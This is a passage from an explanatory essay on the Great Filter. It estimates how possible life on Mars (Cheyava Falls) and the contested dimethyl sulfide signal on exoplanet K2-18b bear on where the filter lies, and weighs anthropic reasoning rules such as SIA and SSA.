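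6. They rule out other explanations that people have proposed since the announcement.
7. Independent observations confirm some further behaviour that life there should show.

Cheyava Falls clearly passes the first step. It arguably passes the next two, since contamination from the rover is a poor explanation for minerals inside a rock, and microbes make the same minerals in mud on Earth. It doesn't pass the fourth, because non-biological explanations are still possible. The sixth step would have been useful in 1996, when the claim about the Martian meteorite was announced. The claim later lost most of its support as researchers found ways to produce the meteorite's features without life.

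None of the seven steps involves checking whether the life is related to ours, so a claim could reach the top of the scale and still leave us at 30% in the example instead of 33%.

The scale doesn't give probabilities, but we can work out how each level of confidence would affect the future share. It is 30% if Mars has life of unknown origin and 17.5% if Mars has none. If c is the probability that Mars has or once had life:

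future share = 17.5% + 12.5% × c

Before any search, c is 20% and the formula gives the original 20%. If a sample makes us half sure, the future share is about 24%. At 90% it is about 29%. (This treats the sample as settling the question for the whole planet. If a lifeless sample would only return us to 20%, because there might be life elsewhere on Mars, being half sure would give 25%.)

To raise the probability of life from 20% to 50%, the spots would have to be four times as likely to appear on a Mars with life as on a Mars without it. People who agree on that ratio could still disagree about the rock. Someone certain that life starts easily would go from a 30% chance of life on Mars to 63%, while someone certain that it doesn't would go from 5%, counting only life related to Earth's, to 17%. Anyone who uses the formula has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she doubts the spots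 because she thinks life is hard to start, she can't also treat that doubt as new evidence that life is hard to start.

Hurowitz and colleagues don't estimate the ratio, and four is only an illustration. Even a ratio of four would add only four percentage points to the future share, so Cheyava Falls currently gives little reason to change one's view of the Great Filter.

### When might we know more?

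There is no confirmed way to bring the core from Cheyava Falls to Earth. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) had planned to collect Perseverance's samples, but one estimate was that this would cost about $11 billion and the samples would arrive in 2040. A later estimate was about $8 billion and 2035, as David (2026) reports in *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home*. NASA ended the programme because of the cost. It will start looking for alternatives in January 2027 and, as Smith (2026) writes in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, hopes to have recommendations by the end of that year. NASA would then have to fund and build whatever the study recommends.

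China may get Martian material to Earth first. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 in 2028 and return about 500 grams in 2031, but the mission will collect its own samples, so it can't settle what made the spots at Cheyava Falls.

ESA also plans to launch the Rosalind Franklin rover in 2028. It should be able to drill up to two metres down, where radiation has done less damage, and to separate left-handed molecules from right-handed ones. If the molecules have survived, it could therefore carry out one of the tests for a second origin without bringing samples back. The White House had proposed to cancel NASA's contribution, but Congress provided $73.9 million for it in the 2026 budget, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

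Answers from the icy moons will probably take longer. NASA launched Europa Clipper in October 2024, and it should reach Jupiter in 2030 and fly past Europa nearly fifty times. Its task is to find out whether Europa could support life, but its instruments aren't designed to detect life there.

Enceladus is easier to sample because it sprays water from its ocean into space through cracks in the ice. A spacecraft could collect fresh material without drilling, and if anything lives in that ocean, its molecules might be intact enough to test for a separate origin. In 2024 a committee advising ESA ranked Enceladus the best target for a large mission to look for life on an icy moon. The mission would launch in the 2040s and arrive in the 2050s.

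## What would signs of life on exoplanets, or their absence, show?

Life on an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star, would be better evidence of a second origin than life on Mars, but it would be much harder to confirm. Rocks often travel between Earth and Mars and could have carried life with them, while the spread of life between stars remains speculative. Exoplanets are numerous, so astronomers could check dozens of them and estimate how often life occurs. But they couldn't bring back a sample or examine a genetic code. They would have only the light from a distant planet, and chemistry without life might explain that light equally well.

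### The claim about K2-18b

Astronomers often study an exoplanet's atmosphere when the planet passes in front of its star and some starlight shines through the atmosphere on its way to Earth. Each gas absorbs its own set of wavelengths, so the planet blocks slightly more light at those wavelengths. Astronomers plot the amount blocked at each wavelength as a spectrum and look for a mixture of gases that would reproduce it.

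The most discussed example is K2-18b, a planet about 124 light years away that is 2.6 times as wide as Earth and nearly nine times as massive. In 2023 astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) reported methane and carbon dioxide there, along with a weak hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS). On Earth, nearly all DMS comes from marine life. The planet could be a "hycean" world, with a water ocean under a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. But *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) notes that its density would also fit an ocean of magma under a thicker atmosphere.

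The 2023 data covered near-infrared wavelengths. The same group then observed one pass at longer, mid-infrared wavelengths. *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) reported DMS, the related gas dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), or both, at three-sigma significance. The group called for more observations and for research on how these gases could form without life.

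The three-sigma figure comes from comparing two models of the atmosphere, one with the two gases and one without, so it doesn't mean a 99.7% chance of life, or even of DMS. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio as about 3, which means the spectrum was about 20 times as probable under the model with DMS or DMDS as under the model without them. The ratio doesn't measure how either model compares with a third one.

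### What the reanalyses found

*K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues, 2025) argues that the signal came from the instrument. The detector records the spectrum in rows of pixels, and astronomers average neighbouring rows to reduce noise. When Stevenson and colleagues grouped the rows as the original team had, they got the same spectrum. They then averaged the rows in groups of eight and repeated the analysis with eight different starting rows. A real signal should hardly depend on where the grouping starts, but only one of the eight versions favoured DMS or DMDS. Three favoured no gas in particular, and four favoured chloroethane, which on Earth comes mainly from factories.

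They also combined the mid-infrared data with the earlier near-infrared data and found that DMS and ethylene explained the spectrum about equally well. Ethylene is a simple hydrocarbon that light can produce from methane. Another joint analysis, *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), processed the data in three ways and also found no significant evidence for DMS or DMDS.

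Many other gases could also produce the same features. Universe Today's *How the Evidence for Alien Life on K2-18 b Evaporated* describes a study led by Luis Welbanks that tried more than 90 other models, almost all of which fitted at least as well as DMS. One hydrocarbon, propyne, fitted better. If ten gases fitted equally well and had seemed equally plausible beforehand, each would have only a 10% chance of being the right one, even if the signal was real.

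The claim remained unconfirmed in 2026. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) explains the planet without invoking DMS and finds no strong evidence that its interior is rich in water. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) still argues that the planet has an ocean.

Binet and colleagues, who include Madhusudhan, compared ten planets to test whether the instrument had caused the features in K2-18b's spectrum. A fault in the instrument should produce similar features on all of them, including planets far too hot for life. They found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two other temperate planets but not on the other seven, and concluded that the features probably come from real gases. However, each planet's mid-infrared spectrum comes from a single pass, and they say that more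 observations are needed to identify the gases and determine whether life made them. Since even the group behind the original claim doesn't say that it has found life, K2-18b gives us little reason to change our estimate of where the filter lies.

### Gases that life didn't make

A secure detection of DMS would not prove that K2-18b has life. Astronomers have found DMS in a comet and in interstellar gas, where nothing lives. Models of K2-18b's atmosphere also suggest that DMS could form there without life.

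The same problem affects more familiar biosignatures. *Life Beyond the Solar System* (2018) describes progress in understanding how lifeless planets could produce similar signs, such as oxygen. Most of Earth's oxygen comes from photosynthesis, but researchers have proposed several processes that could fill an atmosphere with it without life. They have also found ways to recognise some of these processes from other features of the planet.

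Stevenson and colleagues judge the claimed sign of life on K2-18b by five questions that astrobiologists adopted as a community standard. Is the signal real? Have researchers identified its source? Could something other than life produce it? Would life be likely to produce it in that environment? Does any independent evidence support the biological explanation? They think the claim fails at the first question.

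A survey of many planets could partly make up for doubts about each one. Suppose astronomers check 60 planets for a gas present on one in a thousand lifeless planets (an invented rate). If none of the 60 had life, there would be about a 6% chance of finding the gas on exactly one. If one planet in 60 had life and the gas, the chance would be 37%. No other fraction gives a higher chance, so a single detection could favour life by a factor of at most about 6.5. Two detections could favour it by up to about 165, and three by up to about 7,000.

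These ratios assume that false alarms are independent. If unrecognised chemistry produces the gas on every planet of a certain type, finding it on ten such planets is no better evidence of life than finding it on one. This is a concern with Binet and colleagues' result, since the three planets with hints are all cool and two to three times as wide as Earth, with hydrogen-rich atmospheres.

### How many planets would a survey need?

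If a fraction f of planets have a detectable biosignature, the chance that one planet lacks it is 1 − f. The chance that N planets in a row all lack it is (1 − f)^N. To rule out a fraction as high as f with confidence c, astronomers need to check enough planets to bring that chance down to 1 − c. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* gives the resulting formula:

planets needed = log(1 − c) / log(1 − f)

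For a confidence of 95% and a fraction of 5%, the number of planets needed is log(0.05)/log(0.95), or about 58, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues round to 60. If astronomers checked 60 planets and found no biosignature, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such planets have one. At the same confidence, the number needed for small fractions is close to 3 divided by the fraction, so a limit of 1% would take about 300 planets and a limit of 0.1% about 3,000.

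The same formula works for a technosignature search, but only inhabited planets count, because technology can't develop without life. If 5% of the 60 planets have life, about three are inhabited. Finding no technology on those three would be unsurprising even if it were common, so up to 64% of inhabited planets could still have it. If all 60 have life, finding no technology would put that fraction below 5%.

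The 64% limit assumes that life is as common as an empty biosignature survey allows. If the true fraction of inhabited planets is far below 5%, probably none of the 60 has life, and a search for technology would show nothing about how often life leads to it.

### Common or rare, life or technology

Haqq-Misra and colleagues consider what each combination of results would suggest about the filter. The last column gives roughly how many habitable planets they think astronomers would need to observe.

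| Life | Technology on inhabited planets | Where the filter would be | Planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Behind us, or nowhere | 50 |
| Common | Rare | Close to us, in the recent past or the near future | 100 |
| Rare | Common | Behind us, at the origin of life | 300 |
| Rare | Rare | Unclear, with Earth perhaps among the first to get this far | 3,000 |

They divide the second case further. They would place the filter between the origin of life and a complex biosphere if most inhabited planets had only a little life, though another filter could still lie ahead of us. They would expect humanity to face serious difficulties if most inhabited planets had abundant life but none had technology. In the third case, another explanation is that life may have begun once and then spread between the stars, so that life on all the technological planets shares an ancestor.

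As before, the first row concerns whether civilizations survive, not whether they expand. The second row is more complicated than it looks. In the example with three places, finding that life is common would leave the middle steps with a weight of 40 and the future with 20. Suppose we split the future's 20 equally between civilizations soon dying and civilizations lasting but never expanding. A search for technosignatures might have a 60% chance of finding civilizations that last and no chance of finding those that soon die.

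If the search found no technology, the weights would be 40 for the middle steps, 10 for early death and 4 for civilizations that last. The probability of a future filter, which combines early death and lasting civilizations, would fall from 33% to 26% (14/54). Only the discovery that life is common would have raised it. But the probability of early death would rise from 17% to 19%, so Haqq-Misra and colleagues have some reason to worry about our survival in this case, even though a past filter would also become more likely.

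### Would an empty survey be reassuring?

Finding no life on 60 planets would be only slightly reassuring, because 5% is enormous compared with 10⁻²². Astronomers would have a 94% chance of finding none if life arose on one planet in a thousand, and would be practically certain to find none if it arose on one in 10²². The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so the survey would hardly help us choose between these possibilities.

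Yet the choice matters. If life arose on one planet in a thousand, it would have arisen on 10¹⁹ of the 10²² planets, and the later steps would have to stop nearly all of them. If it arose on one in 10²², the later steps could all be easy. To show with 95% confidence that the fraction is below 10⁻²², astronomers would have to check about 3 × 10²² planets, three times as many as we have assumed exist.

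We can compare an empty survey with a successful one using the earlier stick, which is 22 orders of magnitude long and broken at random into pieces for r, s and q. If the survey is empty, r is at most 5%, or about 10⁻¹·³, so its piece is at least 1.3 orders long. If one planet in 60 had life, r would be about 1/60 and its piece about 1.8 orders long, leaving 20.2 for s and q. These figures treat the limits as exact and assume that every inhabited planet shows a biosignature.

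| Result of checking 60 planets | Average length of q's piece | Chance that q is above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No survey yet | 7.3 orders | 8.9% |
| No life found | 6.9 orders | 9.4% |
| Life found on one planet | 10.1 orders | 5.0% |

As with Mars, finding no life changes our chance of having an easy future step much less than finding life does. Finding none raises that chance by half a percentage point, while finding life on one exoplanet lowers it by almost four.

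An empty survey would be even less informative if life often left no visible trace. Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, point out that a distant observer could have detected oxygen on Earth for only about two billion years, roughly half its history. If other inhabited planets are similar, a survey showing that at most 5% of planets have visible biospheres would mean that at most about 10% are inhabited.

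### How sure must each observation be?

In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) calculate how tightly a survey that finds nothing would limit the fraction of planets with some feature. They try five priors for that fraction, from optimistic to extremely pessimistic. With perfect observations, finding the feature on none of about 40 planets would put the fraction below 20% at 99.9% confidence, and finding it on none of about 80 would put it below 10%. With samples this large, the choice of prior makes little difference to the limit.

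If a survey of a few dozen planets found no signs of life, people with different priors could agree on an upper limit for the fraction of planets where life arises, but their estimates below that limit would still depend heavily on their priors. Someone who thinks that life arises on one planet in a thousand and someone who thinks it arises on one in 10²⁰ would both accept that the fraction is below 10%, and neither would have to change her mind. Angerhausen and colleagues suggest that such surveys could reveal the origin of life to be extremely rare even where conditions are suitable, but a few dozen planets could show only that it isn't common.

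They also consider two kinds of error. The first is including planets that don't belong in the sample, such as a small gas planet that astronomers have mistaken for a rocky one. Observing more planets can make up for this. If half of them don't belong, doubling the sample is enough. The second is overlooking life. If astronomers assume that they have wrongly labelled 20% of the planets as lifeless, their best estimate of the inhabited fraction cannot fall below 20%, however many planets they check.

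That is a worst case, because it assumes that the overlooked life exists. Astronomers can overlook life only on planets that have it. If they missed it on 20% of those planets, the chance of detecting life on any one of the 60 planets would be 0.8f instead of f, and the limit would rise only from 5% to about 6%.

### What would one secure detection show?

Balbi and Grimaldi find that a single detection would be far more informative than an empty survey. They assume that the Milky Way has about 10¹⁰ potentially habitable planets and imagine a search within 100 light years of Earth. About 3,500 of the planets would lie in that region. Their main prior for the number of planets with biosignatures is log-uniform, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁸. (An expected number of 10⁻⁵ would mean about one such planet in 100,000 galaxies like ours.)

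If astronomers checked all 3,500 planets and found one biosignature, the probability that the galaxy has more than 100,000 planets with biosignatures would exceed 95%. The 3,500 are only about one in three million of the galaxy's habitable planets, so finding a biosignature among them would be very unlikely if the galaxy had only a few. The most likely number would be around three million. If astronomers had checked only a small fraction of the 3,500, a detection would suggest an even higher number.

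Finding no biosignatures within 100 light years would be unsurprising unless the galaxy had millions of planets with them. If it had 100,000, the expected number within that distance would be 0.035. Even a complete search of that region that found nothing would therefore leave most of the prior unchanged and mainly rule out numbers well above a million.

Balbi and Grimaldi also compare an optimist, whose prior favours many planets with biosignatures, with a pessimist, whose prior favours few. A detection would support the optimist over the pessimist by a factor of more than 100 million. An empty search would support the pessimist over the optimist by a factor of ten only if it covered more than 40% of the planets in the region, about 1,400.

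In the example with three places, a secure detection of life on an exoplanet would raise the future share to 33%, just as independent life on Mars would. If other galaxies are like ours, 100,000 inhabited planets in each would mean about 10¹⁶ in total, and life on practically all of them would have to fail at some later step before producing an expanding civilization.

One doubt about this conclusion is that life might spread between nearby stars, so a neighbour's life could share our origin. Balbi and Grimaldi find that this would weaken the conclusion most if life can spread over about 1,000 light years. The detection might then show only that our part of the galaxy is inhabited, and in some cases it would not favour the optimist at all. They suggest studying separately whether organisms can survive in deep space, to judge how seriously to take this possibility.

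A detection might also be false. One calculation found that false detections would weaken the conclusions of a search for life much more than missed ones, because a detection would change beliefs much more than a non-detection. Someone who is almost certain that life is hard to start would also find a false alarm easier to believe than a second origin, just as they would find it easier to believe that microbes of unknown origin on Mars were related to life on Earth.

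### Which telescopes could do it?

JWST can study potentially habitable planets only around small red stars, and no existing telescope could survey 60 Earth-like planets for biosignatures. That number comes from a 2019 design for LUVOIR, a space telescope with a 15-metre mirror. A version with an 8-metre mirror would have surveyed 30 to 40 planets, and HabEx, a smaller proposed telescope, about 10.

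NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO) draws on both designs. With a 6-metre telescope, it could test for oxygen on about 17 Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars and for water vapour on about 20. Those numbers could rise to 28 and 38 if astronomers already knew where all the planets were, so that HWO didn't have to search for them.

The Large Interferometer for Exoplanets (LIFE), another proposed space mission, would combine light from several telescopes to study planets in the mid-infrared. An instrument for Europe's ground-based Extremely Large Telescope (ELT) could look for oxygen on up to 19 planets around nearby red stars in a ten-year survey under the best conditions. The table applies the survey formula to each of these samples, assuming every observation gives a clear answer.

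| Survey | Planets | Limit at 95% confidence if none has a biosignature |
|---|---|---|
| LIFE, 2-metre telescopes | 6 | 39% |
| LIFE, 3.5-metre telescopes | 16 | 17% |
| HWO, looking for oxygen | 17 | 16% |
| ELT, looking for oxygen | 19 | 15% |
| LUVOIR, 15-metre design | 60 | 5% |

In 2025, Angerhausen and colleagues described HWO and LIFE as still under study. In 2020, Balbi and Grimaldi expected JWST and the ELT to have a realistic chance of detecting biosignatures on the most promising planets within a couple of decades. They expected missions like LUVOIR and HabEx to take longer, which suggests that a survey by HWO would not begin before about 2040.

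## Does our own existence already tell us that the filter is ahead?

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from our own existence, and whether it is evidence of a future filter depends on the rule we use. Bostrom thought that knowing of one planet where life began and led to a civilization taught us nothing about how easy those steps were. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, argued that our existence should make us expect a larger filter ahead. If she is right, we should be pessimistic even before we find any extraterrestrial life, and finding microbes on Mars would hardly change our outlook.

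### Every observer lives on a successful planet

We were bound to find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, whether that happens on a large share of suitable planets or on only one in a million billion (10¹⁵). Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. Since this observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, our existence doesn't favour either of them.

The argument works only if the universe has enough planets. With 10²² of them, the harder hypothesis predicts about ten million civilizations, so it's no surprise that at least one exists. With only a thousand planets, the chance of even one civilization would be about one in a trillion, and our existence would be strong evidence against that hypothesis.

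A very severe past filter seems to raise the same problem. If the chance of a planet reaching our stage were 10⁻³⁰, the observable universe would have only one chance in 100 million of containing a civilization. But Bostrom notes that the universe may extend infinitely far beyond the part we can see, in which case even an event this rare would happen somewhere.

### Grace's argument

Grace's conclusion follows most directly from the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation would exist if it were true. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin and creates two people if it lands heads but only one if it lands tails. You know only the setup and that you are one of the people created. Under SIA, heads is twice as likely as tails. Bostrom's reasoning would give each a probability of one half, because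 at least one person would have existed either way.

We can apply the rule to the filter by imagining three worlds, each with three planets. Life can pass through an early stage, our own stage and a final stage. In every world, life on one planet reaches the final stage, since expansion may be rare but not impossible. The worlds differ only in where life stops on the other two planets.

| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching the early stage | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching the final stage | Total |
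|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the early stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

For simplicity, each planet that reaches a stage counts as one observer at that stage. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The three worlds start out equally likely, at 1:1:1.
2. You exist, so SIA weights each world by its total number of observers, which gives 3:5:7.
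3. You find yourself at the middle stage. The share of observers there is 1/3 in the first world, 1/5 in the second and 3/7 in the third. Multiplying by these shares gives 1:1:3.

The probability that the filter lies after our stage has risen from 33% to 60%. The totals cancelled in the last step, so the result depends only on the number of observers at our own stage. With realistic numbers of planets, an enormous number would replace the 3.

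This argument depends on the silence. Our existence raises our estimates of r and s, because large values mean many civilizations like ours. The silence implies that the product rsq is small, so our estimate of q has to fall. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her thesis, Grace makes the same point. SIA favours small past filters, but the whole filter has a minimum size, so the future part must be large.

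### Would another rule give the same answer?

The main rival to SIA is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). It asks us to reason as if we were a random pick from the actual observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. It doesn't favour worlds for having more observers, but it does favour worlds where a larger share of the class is in our position. The answer therefore depends on who belongs to the class. Here is what both rules give for the three worlds above:

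| Rule and reference class | Filter before the early stage | Filter between the early stage and ours | Filter after our stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, our stage only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, early stage and ours | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| SSA, our stage and the final one | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| SSA, all three stages | 35% | 21% | 45% |
| SIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If the reference class includes later stages, a future filter makes our stage a larger share of it, so SSA favours a future filter. If the class includes earlier stages, a filter between them and us makes our stage a smaller share, so SSA counts against a filter there. Filters between stages outside the class have no such effect. If the class contains only our own stage, SSA doesn't change where we should expect the filter, which is Bostrom's answer. This matches Grace's thesis, which finds that the other rules she examines reliably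 raise the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA gives different results with some parameters.

When SSA favours a future filter because the reference class includes later people, the reasoning is the same as in the Doomsday Argument. About 109 billion humans have been born so far. If only 200 billion are ever born, a random human has a better than even chance of being among the first 109 billion. If 200 trillion are born, that chance is a thousand times smaller. So SSA favours the shorter future by a factor of a thousand.

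SIA is a well-known remedy for the Doomsday Argument, because it favours the longer future by the same factor by which the argument disfavours it, so the two effects cancel. The Doomsday Argument compares futures that differ only in how many people come later. The three worlds here also differ in how many observers are at our stage, and SIA brings the pessimism back by favouring the world with the most of them.

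Grace's remaining rule is full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), for which Radford Neal had already obtained similar results. It weights each world by the chance that someone in it has exactly your experiences. That chance is tiny for any one civilization, so a world with three times as many civilizations at our stage gets about three times the weight, and FNC gives the same result as SIA. But the chance can't exceed 1, so if the universe is so large that someone almost certainly has your experiences wherever the filter lies, FNC no longer favours any of the three worlds.

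Only the self-indication assumption gives a large shift toward a larger future filter in nearly every case. A narrow reference class removes the shift under the self-sampling assumption, and a large enough universe removes it under full non-indexical conditioning. The rules therefore agree less than Grace suggests in arguing that we needn't settle which is right because all of them generally point to a larger future filter.

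### How much would microbes add?

In the example with three places, the filter starts with a 20% probability of being in our future and a 40% probability of being at each of the two past locations. Suppose a universe with a future filter holds a million times as many civilizations at our stage as one with a past filter. SIA then multiplies the weight of a future filter, 20, by a million and leaves the combined weight of the past locations at 80, so the probability of a future filter is 99.9996% before any search. Finding microbes of independent origin would eliminate one of the past locations, halving their combined weight to 40 and raising the probability of a future filter to 99.9998%.

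A ratio of a million is modest. We'd expect about one civilization at our stage in the observable universe if the whole filter of 10⁻²² lay behind us, but there could be 10²² if it all lay ahead. The real ratio is probably lower than 10²², because with that many civilizations we might have heard from one of them by now.

The table shows how the effect of searching Mars depends on this ratio. A ratio of 1 corresponds to rejecting SIA.

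| Civilizations at our stage with a future filter, relative to a past one | Future share before the search | Mars has microbes | Mars is sterile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 71% | 83% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9996% | 99.9998% | 99.9995% |

Finding microbes doubles the odds of a future filter in every row, but it barely raises the probability for someone who accepts SIA and is already practically certain of one. Finding Mars sterile couldn't reassure her either. She would also be less surprised by microbes, because she thinks life starts easily. In this example, she would give a 30% chance of finding them, compared with 18% for someone who rejects SIA.

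So someone who rejects SIA could learn the most from searching Mars, and someone who only doubts it could learn nearly as much. For example, if she gives SIA a 10% chance of being the right rule and averages the first and last rows accordingly, her future share is 28% before the search and 40% after a find, assuming the find doesn't change that 10%.

SIA also changes Verendel and Häggström's full Bayesian analysis, which leaves out life on Earth because of the selection effect. SIA would include it with a weight of rs, since the number of civilizations at our stage is proportional to rs. Their model gives the same weight to finding another civilization like ours. Under the independent log-uniform prior, our existence would therefore cut the expected value of q from 0.0042 to about 7 × 10⁻²². Finding microbes would then cut it to about 6 × 10⁻²³, but our chance of expanding would already be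 practically zero.

If r, s and q are all equal, SIA has the opposite effect: it raises expected q from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻⁸, because evidence that the past steps are easy is then also evidence that the future step is easy. Grace's argument, like Hanson's and Bostrom's, requires the future step to be at least partly independent of the past ones.

### A model with expanding civilizations

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) reaches Grace's conclusion from a more detailed model. In the model, civilizations at our stage appear at random across the universe. A fraction q of them expand in every direction at a steady speed and fill each galaxy they reach, which prevents new civilizations from appearing there. Nobody knows how often civilizations like ours appear, so Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude as equally likely over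 a wide range. They then apply SIA, which favours universes where more civilizations like ours appear in unoccupied space at about this point in cosmic history.

We should therefore divide the prior weight of each value of q by q, then rescale. If q is half as large, civilizations like ours can be twice as common before the expanding ones fill the same share of space. If we had thought q was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.0005, the adjustment would make 0.0005 a thousand times as likely as 0.5. The adjustment makes no difference to someone who was already sure that civilizations almost never expand.

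A survey that found no expanding civilizations would not undo the effect. It would put an upper limit on their number, which depends on q multiplied by how often civilizations like ours appear. A universe with many civilizations like ours and a small q would look the same in the survey as one with few of them and a large q.

If a civilization has to clear several independent hurdles before it can expand, we should become more pessimistic about each of them. Suppose we gave equal weight to a 90% and a 10% chance that a civilization like ours survives long enough to expand. The average would be 50%. Dividing each weight by its chance makes the weight on 10% nine times the weight on 90%, and the average falls to 18%. Olson and Ord conclude that we can't attribute the whole shift to harmless obstacles. The adjustment would cancel if humanity began to expand, but by then the estimate would no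 longer be useful.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* adds hard evolutionary steps and the lifetimes of planets to a model of this kind. It arrives at the same division by q, and also finds that, under SIA, there will almost certainly be expanding civilizations in the part of the universe we could ever reach. This can be true even if any one civilization has poor prospects, because there are so many at our stage that a few succeed.

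Grace, Olson and Ord, and the Center on Long-Term Risk agree that the self-indication assumption (SIA) lowers q, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. How far q falls depends on the smallest value the prior allows. The Center on Long-Term Risk assumes that at least one civilization in a hundred expands, so its future filter can stop at most 99 in a hundred. A prior that allows q to be as low as 10⁻²² could put almost the whole filter ahead of us.

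### Is SIA too confident?

A common complaint about SIA is that it favours theories with more observers without limit. Two physical theories might fit every experiment so far equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers. SIA makes that theory a trillion times as likely as the other, so a philosopher could tell physicists which theory is almost certainly true before they ran a test to decide between them. Philosophers call this the Presumptuous Philosopher problem.

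Brian Lacki, whose log log prior appeared earlier, gives a version with a single person. Experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake you once if it lands heads, or every day for a trillion days if it lands tails, erasing your memory each night. When you wake, SIA makes tails a trillion times as likely as heads. The experimenters then tell you that the coin landed heads. Even if you thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that they would lie, you'd have to conclude, at odds of a million to one, that they were lying.

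The same could happen with the filter. If biologists calculated that life starts on only one planet in 10²², a firm believer in SIA might find it easier to believe they had made a mistake.

The filter argument doesn't count every possible observer. In Olson and Ord's derivation, as in the three-world model, the total number of observers cancels out, leaving only the number in our position. Olson and Ord also count civilizations per unit of volume, so their derivation doesn't favour larger universes. And the number of civilizations at our stage can't exceed the number of habitable planets, which limits how far SIA can favour a future filter. But a limit of 10²² is high enough to outweigh almost any evidence we could collect.

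It would be better to test SIA, and Olson and Ord propose a way to do so. In their model, SIA also favours slow expansion, because the volume a civilization fills grows with the cube of its speed. Suppose we were equally unsure whether the fastest practical speed was 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Under SIA, we should then be 99.9% sure that it was 10%. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to build a tiny interstellar probe, aims for 20%. If it succeeded easily and much faster craft began to look practical, that would count against SIA and the pessimistic conclusion it supports about our survival.

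The test works only if we might have overlooked expanding civilizations. Slow ones would be visible long before they arrived, so their absence from the sky is evidence that expansion is fast. If astronomers would have noticed half of the expanding civilizations in view, the same person would be only 63% sure of the lower speed. If they would have noticed all of them, she'd be back at 50%, but the adjustment to q would remain in full. So anyone who is confident that the silence is real, as the Great Filter argument requires, still faces the pessimistic conclusion but can't use the test.

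### What if most observers like us are simulated?

SIA may instead favour a past filter if advanced civilizations run computer simulations of people like us. Suppose that in a universe with a past filter, the one civilization that reaches our stage expands and simulates a trillion civilizations that seem to be at our stage. In a universe with a future filter, a million real civilizations reach our stage, but none lasts long enough to simulate anyone. SIA then favours the past filter by a million to one. Starting from 80% for a past filter and 20% for a future one, the odds become four million to one that the filter is in the past and that we live in a simulation.

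Doubts about whether simulated people could be conscious make little difference. Even if the chance were only one in a thousand, SIA would still favour the past filter by about a thousand to one. In a discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, its author notes that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations like us.

Defenders of the doomsday conclusion can answer that this doesn't improve our own prospects. If we don't live in a simulation, we should leave simulated people out of the count, and SIA favours a future filter just as strongly as before. If we do live in one, we may never reach the simulated stars. Simulating a civilization spread across a galaxy would take far more computing power than simulating one confined to a planet, so most simulations would probably stop before their civilizations spread that far.

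The simulation reply therefore undermines the claim that the real universe has a late filter, but gives us little reason to expect a long future. If we were in a simulation, microbes on Mars would also be much harder to interpret, since they might show only what the simulation includes and not how easily life starts outside it.

### Lacki's objection

*The Noonday argument* (Lacki 2023) criticises the practice of drawing conclusions about the universe from the assumption that we are typical observers. In the parable that gives the paper its title, a teacher tells a student that humans shouldn't expect to live at the exact centre of history. Since 109 billion people have been born, the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion. This reasoning is as valid as the popular version of the Doomsday Argument, which says that we are unlikely to live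 near the beginning or end of history. But the teacher's conclusion is compatible with humanity dying out tomorrow or lasting forever.

Lacki then argues that SSA leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. If solipsism is true, the only observer was bound to be you, whereas a random pick from the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would have had only one chance in 100 billion of being you. Even if you initially gave solipsism one chance in a billion, updating on this would make it about 99% likely.

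This is a serious problem for SSA with a broad reference class, but it doesn't affect the SIA version of Grace's argument. SIA favours the world with 100 billion people by a factor of 100 billion, which cancels the effect and leaves the probability of solipsism at one in a billion.

Lacki's case against SIA rests on the difference between not knowing where you are in the world and not knowing what the world is like. In a hypothetical experiment, you wake once in a short run, and on two days in a long run, without remembering the first. If you know that both runs take place, any given waking has a one in three chance of belonging to the short run. If the experimenters chose only one run and you have no idea how they chose, SIA still gives the short run a one in three chance. Lacki thinks it should be one half, because you were certain to wake in either case and have learned nothing about their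 choice.

The filter resembles the experiment that is run only once. We are trying to work out what our one universe is like, not where we are in a known collection of universes, most of whose inhabitants have a filter ahead of them. On Lacki's view, the number of people who would have existed in some other kind of universe tells us nothing about what ours is like.

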